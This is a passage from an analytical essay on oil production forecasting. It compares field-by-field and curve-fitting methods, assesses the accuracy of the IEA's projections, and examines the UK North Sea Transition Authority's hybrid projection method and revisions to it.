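Advocates of field data make much stronger claims. Jackson of CERA argued in 2006 that a bottom-up method reduces uncertainty by "an order of magnitude" compared with curve fitting. Outsiders can't check this because CERA did not publish its data, methods or assumptions. A tenfold reduction also seems implausible beyond the first few years, because CERA's and PFC's forecasts differed so much.

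The evidence better supports a more modest claim, that field data can show whether a fall in production is temporary. In 1993 Hammond and Mackay fitted a lopsided bell curve to UK production and forecast between 15 and 70 million tonnes for 2000. Actual output was above 130 million. Their curve had tracked a dip in production that Brandt attributes to the Piper Alpha disaster. A forecaster working field by field could have seen that the oil and most of the equipment were still there, and that output would probably recover. Brandt adds that the UK was already well explored, and that in a newer region the forecaster would need many more assumptions about future discoveries.

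Forecasters can also use bottom-up models to answer questions that they can't answer with a curve for the total, such as how a tax change would affect small fields close to existing platforms. Jakobsson's doctoral thesis, *Petroleum Production and Exploration*, argues that such models can reconcile geologists' and economists' views, because they treat a reservoir's declining productivity as one of the limits within which a company tries to maximise profit. This is a good reason to build a detailed model even if it forecasts no better than a simple one.

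### The accuracy of the IEA's projections

*Oil projections in retrospect* (Wachtmeister, Henke and Höök, 2018) is one of the few long records of how detailed oil projections turned out. It compares the projections in the IEA's annual World Energy Outlook from 2000 to 2016 with later production. The table gives the average absolute error five years ahead.

| Projection | Average error after five years |
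|---|---|
| Non-OPEC oil | 4.8% |
| OPEC oil | 8.9% |
| Unconventional oil | 37% |
| Total world supply | 4% |
| Oil price | 37% |

The IEA's projection of the world total was more accurate than its projection of any part because the errors offset one another. The IEA had to lower its projections for OPEC and raise those for unconventional oil, especially American shale. If conventional non-OPEC oil made up 50% of supply, OPEC 40% and unconventional oil 10%, these average errors would add up to a world error of 9.7% if they always went in the same direction.

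The two errors probably offset each other at least partly because OPEC has a reason to produce less when other countries produce more than expected, which is to support the price. This makes the errors negatively correlated. A forecaster for one country can't rely on such an offset, since output from one North Sea field doesn't fall because a neighbouring field produces more than expected.

An error of 4% is also weak evidence of forecasting skill, because world output changes slowly. If it grows by 1% a year, a forecast of no change will be about 5% too low after five years. Wachtmeister's doctoral thesis, *World oil supply in the 21st century*, presents the retrospective as a test of how useful bottom-up modelling is. But the retrospective's published error figures cover only the IEA's projections. Without aggregate extrapolations made on the same dates for comparison, we can't tell whether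 the field-level detail improved accuracy.

The large error for unconventional oil shows a limit of field data. In 2000, shale oil had almost no production record to extrapolate, so a complete database of existing fields would have given little warning of the boom.

### The UK regulator's hybrid method

The UK's North Sea Transition Authority bases the first few years of its projections on field-level information and the later years on a simple curve. It publishes the projections twice a year, most recently in October 2026. The Office for Budget Responsibility draws on them for its fiscal forecasts, and its staff question the regulator about them at "challenge meetings".

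NSTA (2026), in *Process for Producing NSTA Production Projections*, described the method in February:

1. Operators report the production they expect from each field, which gives a total for each year.
2. The regulator adjusts the totals by a contingency. This allows for fields that perform badly or start late, and includes a notional amount for undiscovered fields in areas that companies have already licensed.
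3. After the five-year period that the budget forecast covers, crude oil and natural gas liquids decline by a fixed 9% a year and gas by 13%.

The regulator sets the contingency by judgement, guided by changes since earlier surveys and by other organisations' forecasts. The contingency serves the same purpose as the corrections for operators' optimism in Norway, but it has no published formula. Outsiders can't back-test it as Nesvold and Bratvold did theirs, but they can compare the final projections with later production.

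Changing methods after five years fits Brandt's view of how long field detail remains useful. At a decline of 9% a year, oil output halves in a little over seven years and falls to 15% of its starting level after 20. The regulator keeps the curve simple to avoid "the impression of spurious accuracy", and reviews the decline rates as it gains experience.

Those rates strongly affect the long-run total. Over the 20 years after the switch, a decline of 7% instead of 9% would raise cumulative oil production by 19%, and a decline of 11% would lower it by 15%. Total production also tends to decline more slowly as long-lived fields make up more of it, which a constant rate leaves out. But platform closures could speed up the decline by shutting fields early, so it isn't clear whether 9% is too high or too low.

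*Quantifying the economic implications of UKCS production revisions* (Ward, 2025), written for the industry body OEUK, compares the February 2023 and March 2025 editions of the projections. The later edition projects 135.3 million tonnes of oil equivalent (about 920 million barrels) less production between 2025 and 2050. The reduction averages about 97,000 barrels of oil equivalent a day, which is substantial compared with the UK output of about 620,000 a day that the March 2025 edition projects for 2030.

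Ward attributes the reduction to uncertainty about tax, regulation and policy, and rules out changes in geology. This could plausibly explain part of it, because companies that cancel projects will report lower expected production. But Ward gives no breakdown of the revision, and OEUK is campaigning to replace the Energy Profits Levy, an extra tax on oil and gas profits. Disappointing results from existing fields, a larger contingency or a faster assumed decline after the first five years would also lower the projections.

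NSTA (2022) already described the projections as "not modelled", so a switch from modelling to judgement can't explain the change. To separate the other causes, an outsider would need the long-run decline rates and the operators' combined returns before the contingency for both editions.
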